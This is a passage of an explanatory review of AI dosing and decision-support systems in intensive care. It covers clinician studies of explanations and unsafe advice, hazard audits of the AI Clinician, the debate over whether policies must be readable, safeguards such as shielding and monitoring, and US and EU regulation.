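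Explanations sometimes made decisions harder. One doctor had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but the chart listed a kidney measurement instead, and the doctor had to guess at the connection. Eleven clinicians wanted information that the system lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised, and an explanation of the system's inputs cannot supply it.

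### Deliberately unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested clearly dangerous advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. The doctors chose doses, saw the advice on a screen and then chose again. The researchers had made up the advice, which was safe for four patients but contained an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two.

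Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation:

- how its Q-value compared with those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important measurements
- the three most influential training examples

The doctors then said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead. The study's summary gives a rejection rate of 92%, but this includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, if one was available. Junior doctors asked for help in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. When the nurse argued with the doctors' decisions, two junior doctors let through an unsafe dose they had previously stopped.

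Every recommendation came with explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors would have done worse without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. The advice screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, which was not a significant difference.

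The doctors looked at the explanations a quarter more when the advice was unsafe. They would probably have looked much more if they had relied on the explanations to work out what was wrong. But the increase is not negligible, and the team calculated that its sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. The doctors also did not return to the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They may have recognised an extreme dose immediately, without needing help. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about less obvious errors, for which an explanation would be more useful.

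The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. As in the earlier prescribing study, the ratings predicted behaviour poorly, because doctors who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more.

### When the explanation reveals the fault

Diagnosis is easier to study than treatment because researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with a diagnostic model that did not use reinforcement learning. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Michigan Engineering. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw X-rays highlighting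 the areas that had most influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions.

Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the changes from that figure, as reported by McKnight's Senior Living.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

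The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, although they showed what was wrong with it. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A faithful explanation therefore isn't enough if the reader does not recognise the fault it reveals. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants had not known that models could be systematically biased, so training might help.

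Explanations added little to good advice in another imaging study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this second gain was not significant.

### Confidence and faulty explanations

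*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a deep network that predicts insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with the network's advice, and finally with the advice and an explanation based on a variant of Shapley values. At least a week passed between stages. The researchers compared these doses with those of three specialists.

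| Help given | Average difference from the specialists (units) | Clinicians' confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Advice | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Advice and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with both advice and an explanation than they had unaided, and most of the benefit was among junior clinicians. But adding the explanation did not significantly improve on advice alone. Because the clinicians saw the same cases in every stage, some of the gain could have come from practice. Their confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy, which could be dangerous if the advice were wrong.

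In ten cases, the team secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones by shuffling the measurements and their supposed contributions. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss, with junior clinicians affected most. So, at least in this small group, clinicians paid attention to the explanations, and bad ones could mislead them.

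To produce its good explanations, the team had specialists review early versions, and the engineers then added rules that made the explanations conform to medical knowledge. These rules could hide the network's errors from doctors. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after their lunchtime insulin was cut from 6 units to 3. The original explanation presented this combination as a reason for a lower dose. After the team added a rule, the explanation presented it as a reason for a higher one, although the network had not changed. If the network had learned the wrong response, the doctor would not see that in the corrected explanation. Specialists judged the revised explanations more correct, but they were comparing them with medical knowledge, which does not test whether the explanations are faithful to the network.

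### Overreliance and the form of the advice

Overreliance means following advice that one should have rejected. One proposed remedy is to give clinicians less direct advice so that they think for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports a randomised experiment that tested this idea with 228 American critical-care physicians. The AI system used a deep network to find similar past patients and favoured the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It did not use reinforcement learning, and the experiment did not test explanations.

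The physicians saw up to six difficult cases, chosen partly because the system tended to do badly on such patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment for each case beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
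| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The most direct advice had the best result, although it was not significantly better than no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation often improved on it by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. This resembles the negotiation Sivaraman and colleagues had observed. Physicians still relied on the advice too much to some extent. They chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the recommendation, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

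Explanations may also serve purposes other than helping clinicians decide whether to trust a system. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) conducted a think-aloud study with 25 physicians and argued in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that researchers should examine how each piece of information changes a clinician's reasoning. For example, a chart might prompt a doctor to consider another treatment even if the doctor rejects the system's choice.

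### Why agreement is a poor measure of safety

Developers often use reinforcement learning to try to improve on current practice. A policy can improve on it only when its advice differs from what the doctor would have done, and those are also the cases where it can do harm. Suppose the advice differs for 20 of 100 patients and is better for 12 of them and worse for 8, with benefits and harms of equal size.

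| Doctor's response to the 20 disagreements | Better advice accepted | Worse advice accepted | Patients helped minus patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts all | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Accepts half of each kind | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Accepts mostly the better advice | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The last two doctors each accept 10 recommendations, so they have the same agreement rate, but one achieves four times the benefit of the other. An explanation that persuaded doctors to accept more of both good and bad advice would raise agreement without making them better at telling the two apart.

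Researchers can't fill in such a table for real sepsis patients because nobody knows which doses are best, so they rely on expert judgement. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, which is a reasonable way to test whether doctors catch blunders. But by that standard, a new and better treatment would count as an error if experts had not yet recognised its value. The team acknowledges that clinicians will have to distinguish harmful advice from unfamiliar but better advice, though its experiment did not test whether they can.

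Explanations could even make this harder. Nagendran and colleagues point out that clinicians who judge an explanation by whether it makes physiological sense are unlikely to accept one based on a pattern they have never noticed. In Sivaraman and colleagues' think-aloud study, eight clinicians expected the system to follow existing guidelines. One suggested that it could win a doctor's trust by matching 95% of that doctor's decisions. Such a system might save the doctor work, but it could improve treatment only in the remaining 5%.

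### Auditing the policy before use

An audit does not have to settle each disagreement while a patient waits. Experts can decide in advance which actions would be dangerous and count how often the policy takes them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. They defined four hazards:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure
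- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid

Doctors took one of these hazardous actions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points, or about 2.2%. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. After the team retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

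The audit did not use explanations of individual doses, so the same count would work for an opaque network. The result depends on whether the experts listed the right hazards. Doctors had left very low blood pressure essentially untreated in 53.7% of the cases where it occurred. The team suggests that doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so some of these "unsafe" decisions may have been sound. The list also omits dangers such as the abrupt dose changes that Jia and colleagues had found in a deep policy.

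Explanations might help experts find hazards that nobody thought to list. Clinicians who inspected the charts of Zhang and colleagues' readable policy noticed several doubtful recommendations, but the study had no comparison group without the charts. The bedside experiments didn't test this because their participants judged one case at a time and never saw the whole policy. Researchers could test it directly by giving several expert panels a policy with known faults, providing explanations to only some of them, and counting the faults each panel finds.

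## Must a policy be understood before it is deployed?

If experts can find faults by examining a whole policy, a hospital might refuse to install any policy that its experts cannot read. Researchers disagree about whether it should. The case for refusing has four premises:

1. A learned policy may act on something other than what its makers intended.
2. Old records and small trials cannot rule this out.
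3. Reading the policy can reveal it.
4. Finding such a fault before the policy affects patients is worth what readability costs.

Understanding a policy here means being able to read the rule that turns a patient's measurements into a dose. This does not require knowing how the drug works in the body.

### Unintended rules

Policies can learn unintended rules. One deep sepsis policy lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, and agents trained on the game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. Both had scored well on their developers' usual measures.

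One objection to requiring that a policy be understood is that doctors can't fully explain their decisions either. Few could write down the rule they use to set a vasopressor dose, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. But a hospital can question a doctor, and medical training rules out many absurd choices. A faulty policy also repeats its error wherever a hospital installs it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. The comparison is still useful because a policy with a few hidden faults could do less harm than the care it replaces.

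### What trials can miss

Any estimate from old records can inherit their confounding and timing errors. A trial avoids most of these problems, but a small one can easily miss rare harm. If none of n patients comes to harm, the highest true rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

None of the 16 patients in the trial of RL-DITR, the insulin system, had a severe episode of low blood sugar, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% (the upper 95% confidence limit). When none of n patients has an episode and n is large, this limit is about 3/n, so after 3,000 patients without an episode it would be 0.1%.

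Trials of that size are possible, as VASSPR showed with nearly 4,000 patients in septic shock. But even a large trial mainly measures an average. Suppose a policy lowers mortality from 20% to 18% in most patients but raises it to 30% in an unrecognised 5%. Overall mortality falls to 18.6%, so the policy looks successful. In a trial of 4,000 people, each arm would include about 100 of the vulnerable patients, and about 30 of them would die under the policy, compared with 20 under usual care. A gap of that size arises by chance about one time in ten, and the researchers would see it only if they examined those patients separately.

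Defenders of trials can answer that the policy would still save lives overall, and that drugs have the same problem. That is a good reason to prefer the policy to usual care, but a weaker reason to skip a check that might have protected the other 5%.

### Would reading the policy reveal the fault?

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case from the 1990s in which researchers had trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the team decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

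These models only predicted risk, but inspecting a treatment policy has also exposed doubtful advice. Clinicians who examined Zhang and colleagues' charts questioned, for example, the advice to leave the patients with the lowest blood pressure untreated. The team argues that clinicians could not have questioned a black-box policy this way.

However, someone reading a policy would probably miss faults in how developers prepared the data, and researchers found the reversed response to lactate without reading the policy. Reading helps most with faults that nobody has thought to test for, provided that the policy is short enough to read and the reader knows enough medicine to notice them.

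Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is among the other 10%.

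Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had helped develop an early deep reinforcement learning policy for sepsis, took a similar view of explanations in 2021 with Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, but drew a different conclusion. They argued that current methods, such as saliency maps, cannot reassure a doctor about a decision for one patient. They recommended thorough validation instead, at the developers' hospital and elsewhere, though they accepted that explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases. The experiments with clinicians mostly support their doubts about bedside explanations, but do not count against Rudin's proposal, because none gave clinicians a complete, readable policy to inspect.

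Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that doctors need more than accuracy figures and explanations of single decisions. They also need to know why they should rely on the system in their particular ward, including what its developers assumed, how they measured success and who checks for failures. Theunissen and Browning called this an institutional explanation. A hospital could provide one even for an opaque policy. Without one, a doctor could read and understand a policy but still be unable to tell whether its data suited the ward.

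### Is readability worth its cost?

Rudin argues that readable models are not usually much less accurate than complex ones. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, she says, many different models often fit about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The arthritis study fits this argument, since its trees predicted doctors' choices slightly better than a neural network did, but for the walking robots, small trees did much worse than the networks they copied. Rudin's argument is also easier to apply to prediction than to treatment, because developers can measure the accuracy of both models on new cases but cannot measure how many lives two treatment policies would save without trying them.

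Suppose a hospital group expects to treat 50,000 patients and can use either an opaque policy or a readable one. If the opaque policy is sound, it will save 2 more lives per 1,000 patients than the readable one, or 100 in total. But there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause 20 extra deaths per 1,000.

| What happens if there is a fault | Expected lives gained if sound | Expected lives lost if faulty |
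|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever notices | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |
| The group withdraws the policy after 3,200 patients | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 64 = about 6 |

If the group knew its usual mortality rate well, it would need roughly 3,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%. The opaque policy is a much better choice if monitoring catches the fault but slightly worse if the fault goes unnoticed, so the case for readability is strongest where other safeguards are weak.

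The example also assumes that the opaque policy has an advantage, which no trial on patients has yet shown. Until one does, a hospital that chooses the opaque policy accepts an extra risk for a benefit that may not exist.

Another argument for readability applies even to policies without faults. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that opaque systems conflict with patient-centred medicine, because a doctor who does not know why a system recommends a treatment cannot properly discuss it with the patient. The argument has some force for cancer or arthritis, where people weigh the same side effects differently, but less for a patient who is unconscious with septic shock. Doctors can also discuss a treatment's known benefits and risks without knowing how a system selected it. Many patients may find it more useful to know the reward than the policy, since they can then see whether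 the developers valued survival, comfort or a shorter hospital stay.

### Is a drug trial a fair comparison?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required explanations of the kind people demand from software. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and scientists still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, so London puts more trust in careful testing. On this view, hospitals should use an accurate opaque system for the specific task on which researchers have validated it. Patients could die if hospitals chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain.

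Researchers have already tested opaque software in randomised trials. Jia and colleagues cite one in which a deep-learning system helped doctors find more growths during bowel examinations. In another, patients in the group with a tool that predicted severe sepsis had shorter stays and were less likely to die in hospital. These tools detected or predicted a condition and left the choice of treatment to clinicians.

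Aspirin is only a partial analogy for a deep dosing policy. People took the drug before anyone knew how it worked, but they could read the instructions on the packet, and a doctor can work out in advance that a patient with a stomach ulcer should avoid it. A deep dosing policy has no readable instructions, so nobody can tell what it will recommend for an unusual patient without running it. In this respect it is more like an experienced specialist whose judgement nobody has written down. Hospitals do rely on such specialists, but only after years of supervised practice.

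Software also depends on its surroundings more than a drug does. Aspirin acts the same way whether a nurse records urine output every hour or every six hours, but a policy that uses urine output as an input could recommend a different dose. Its performance can also change when a hospital buys new monitors or adopts a new guideline. Zhao therefore recommends that every claim about a policy specify the site, patients, working routine and degree of autonomy involved in testing it.

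The objection that a policy brings about new states applies much more to tests on old records than to trials. During a trial the policy affects treatment, so researchers can observe the states it leads to. They would need further evidence if the hospital later gave the policy more authority, for example by letting it adjust the pump without a doctor's approval.

Policy updates are harder to fit into the comparison. If developers retrain a policy every month, a two-year trial may end up having evaluated a version that no hospital uses. Developers can freeze the policy and treat each new version as a new product, or, like the Oralytics team, fix the learning procedure in advance and test that. Jia and colleagues also report doubts about cost, staff training and the confusion of running two working routines side by side. These doubts have led some researchers to suggest comparing a ward before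 and after it adopts a system. Such a study is cheaper, but other changes during the study can distort the result.

Trials are still necessary, but because of these differences, a successful trial supports only the version tested, in the setting where it was tested. A hospital needs some other protection if the version or the setting changes.

### Limits, blocks and constrained training

Several safeguards work without anyone understanding the policy. The simplest is a hard dose limit. For example, software between the policy and the pump can reject any vasopressor rate above a set maximum. A more selective check, called shielding, blocks actions that would be dangerous given the patient's condition.

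Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 50, and the policy gives no treatment a Q-value of 62, a low vasopressor dose 60 and a high dose 55. A rule forbids leaving such a patient untreated, so the system recommends the low dose. If developers add the rule only after training, the Q-values for earlier steps will still assume that the policy can obtain 62 here. To correct them, developers can train with the rule in place and let the target include only permitted actions:

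r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over the permitted actions a′

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous step falls from 61.4 to 59.4. The policy may then select a different action earlier, one that avoids a state where the rule restricts it.

Constrained training instead limits how often the policy does something undesirable. One common method maximises

average return − λ × (average number of hazardous actions − allowed number)

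The weight λ rises while the policy takes more hazardous actions than allowed and falls when it takes fewer, so developers choose a limit instead of guessing the size of a penalty. But the limit applies only to the average, so a policy that gives one patient in 100 a lethal dose satisfies a limit of one hazardous action per 100 patients. Zhao warns that such constraints may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that the system may need to block individual actions.

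All of these methods require someone to name the hazard beforehand. Jia and colleagues found abrupt dose changes in a deep sepsis policy. A limit on each dose would not have prevented them, because every dose was within the permitted range. Blocking them requires a separate rule about the size of a change. Reading a policy or testing it widely can show which rules it needs. The rules are short and readable, so a shielded network is partly readable, and its opaque part chooses only among the actions the rules allow.

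### The hazard tests on the AI Clinician

The 2022 audit by Festor and colleagues shows how much penalties alone can achieve. In their overall counts, the AI Clinician chose slightly fewer hazardous actions than the doctors, and a retrained version chose 12% fewer.

For each treatment, the team used expert opinion and earlier research to define one way of giving too little and one way of giving too much. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has. The table shows the doctors' record at the 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III.

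| Hazardous action | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | 661 | 356 (54%) |
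| More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The four counts add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the study's total of 21,489. Some decisions may have met two definitions, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician chose significantly fewer hazardous actions than the doctors for three of the hazards, but the difference was not significant for withholding fluid from patients with low central venous pressure. These results are probably less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treated each decision as independent even though many decisions concerned the same patient.

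Doctors may have had sound reasons for other "hazardous" decisions besides tolerating low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Patients with certain kinds of bleeding around the brain sometimes need an unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Untreated low pressure made up about 70% of the doctors' hazardous decisions, so the count depends heavily on how many were deliberate. Other decisions look more like mistakes. Sicker patients were more likely to be on a high vasopressor dose while their pressure was high, and Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have forgotten to reduce the dose.

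In retraining, the team set the 30-point penalty by trial and error and applied it wherever a doctor in the records had taken a hazardous action. The new policy, learned by Q-learning, gave low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because this avoided leaving low blood pressure untreated. It still chose a hazardous action at 1.9% of decision points.

With a penalty, the learner can still choose a hazardous action if it expects a large enough benefit in return. On the AI Clinician's original scale, from −100 for death to 100 for survival, and ignoring discounting, a hazardous action is still worth choosing if the learner estimates that it raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. That estimate could easily be wrong for a treatment with few examples. Zhao argues that developers should not represent firm clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because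 optimisation can trade them away. Blocking the four actions would have reduced the count to zero, but it would also have stopped the system from recommending them for patients who needed them.

Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety with little loss of performance. They estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the doctors' treatment at 0. Some fall was inevitable because the retrained policy's score included the new penalties. But if the scale still ran from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and a value of 0 would mean that about half died, whereas 22.5% died in the original study's records. The hazard counts are therefore more believable than the performance estimates. The team describes the approach as necessary but not sufficient.

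### Override, silent trials and monitoring

A clinician who can reject the advice protects patients from errors that no rule anticipated. This works best if the clinician has an independent opinion to compare with the advice. In the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed, the doctor chooses a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. This order also lets researchers measure how much the advice changes the doctor's decision. The team expected hospitals to drop the initial choice once they trusted the system, which would save time but remove some of the protection. In the simulated ward, even doctors who had chosen a dose first would have let about one in six unsafe doses go ahead.

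The policy can also withhold a recommendation. Zhao recommends that developers decide in advance how a system should respond when it is uncertain, for example by requesting another measurement, offering fewer options or passing the decision to a person. A sepsis policy might give no recommendation if the records contain fewer than 50 similar patients. It would then cover fewer patients, but it could do more good than a policy that always gives a recommendation. This safeguard would fail if the system's estimates of its own uncertainty were wrong.

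Silent trials are a good way to test these parts together, since researchers can count how often the system blocks a dose, declines to advise or receives faulty data. They cannot show how clinicians will respond to the system's advice, because clinicians do not see it during the trial.

The hospital has to keep monitoring the policy after launch. Deaths are a slow signal, as the figure of 3,200 patients suggests, so Zhao also recommends tracking the pattern of recommended actions, the override rate, results for different patient groups and the quality of incoming data. A sudden doubling of high-dose recommendations could show within days that a laboratory had changed its units. If the hospital has agreed beforehand on what would trigger a rollback, staff can return to an earlier version or to ordinary care without first proving that the policy has harmed anyone, although this protects only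 future patients.

Developers can present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Jia and colleagues note that the British nuclear, defence and railway industries must produce safety cases, and that England's National Health Service requires them for health software. The health service's software standards assume that people have written the program's rules, so the standards are hard to apply to a learned policy. A safety case can be made for a policy that people cannot read, but it then needs stronger evidence from tests, limits and monitoring.

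### The law in the United States

American law does not require a treatment policy to be readable, but it uses a related test to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional with recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any criterion is still lawful, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require evidence before it goes on sale.

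FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was issued in January and is final but non-binding. For independent review, FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. The recommended account can cover machine learning, and FDA does not ask for a model that a person can work through by hand. This approach is closer to Theunissen and Browning's institutional explanation than to Rudin's readable model. Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), also includes FDA's statement that seeing how the logic applied to their patient will help clinicians. Developers of an opaque network may find that difficult to provide.

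A policy for septic shock would probably count as a device, however readable it was. FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, it treats predicting heart trouble within the next 24 hours as a device function. A policy could also count as a device because it analyses a continuous stream of measurements or gives one specific treatment instruction. FDA does not intend to enforce the rules in some cases where only one option is clinically appropriate, but that is rarely true of sepsis doses.

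Software for less urgent decisions can more easily escape device regulation. The guidance's examples include a program that ranks treatments for a patient's type of arthritis and one that suggests several intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests. A readable arthritis policy that offered several treatments might therefore escape regulation too. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA moved the restriction on time-critical decisions from one criterion to another but still did not define "time-critical", so developers cannot be sure whether it applies to decisions of intermediate urgency.

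In 2022, Congress created the predetermined change control plan for devices that change after approval. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, developers should describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and the risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for an insulin policy might allow yearly retraining on new records if the new version passed fixed tests for dangerous doses. It would not normally allow the developer to extend a policy for adults to children. Regulators can thus approve a process of change, but the plan's value depends on whether the tests would catch a new fault.

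More regulatory changes may follow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such rules could affect learned treatment policies, many of which come from academic hospitals.

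### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes more direct duties on transparency and human control for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need an independent safety assessment under EU device law, which will normally cover software that recommends drug doses.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to overreliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Neither article requires the policy itself to be readable, so a network with sound documentation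 and a useful post-hoc explanation might comply. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so no court has tested how much explanation is enough.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, but not to devices that are high-risk only because of EU product law. A patient whose doctor followed a dosing policy would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

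Under Article 43 of the Act, a system that keeps learning after its launch does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and the assessors examined at the start. This is similar to the American change plan.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date applies to most AI medical devices. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

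Medical devices may never come fully under these duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise the device rules and change their place in the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members test such products and so have a commercial interest, warns that the exemptions could create new risks for patients.

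In November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a final text. Until they do, developers have to prepare for transparency and oversight duties that start in August 2028, though the EU may remove them before then.
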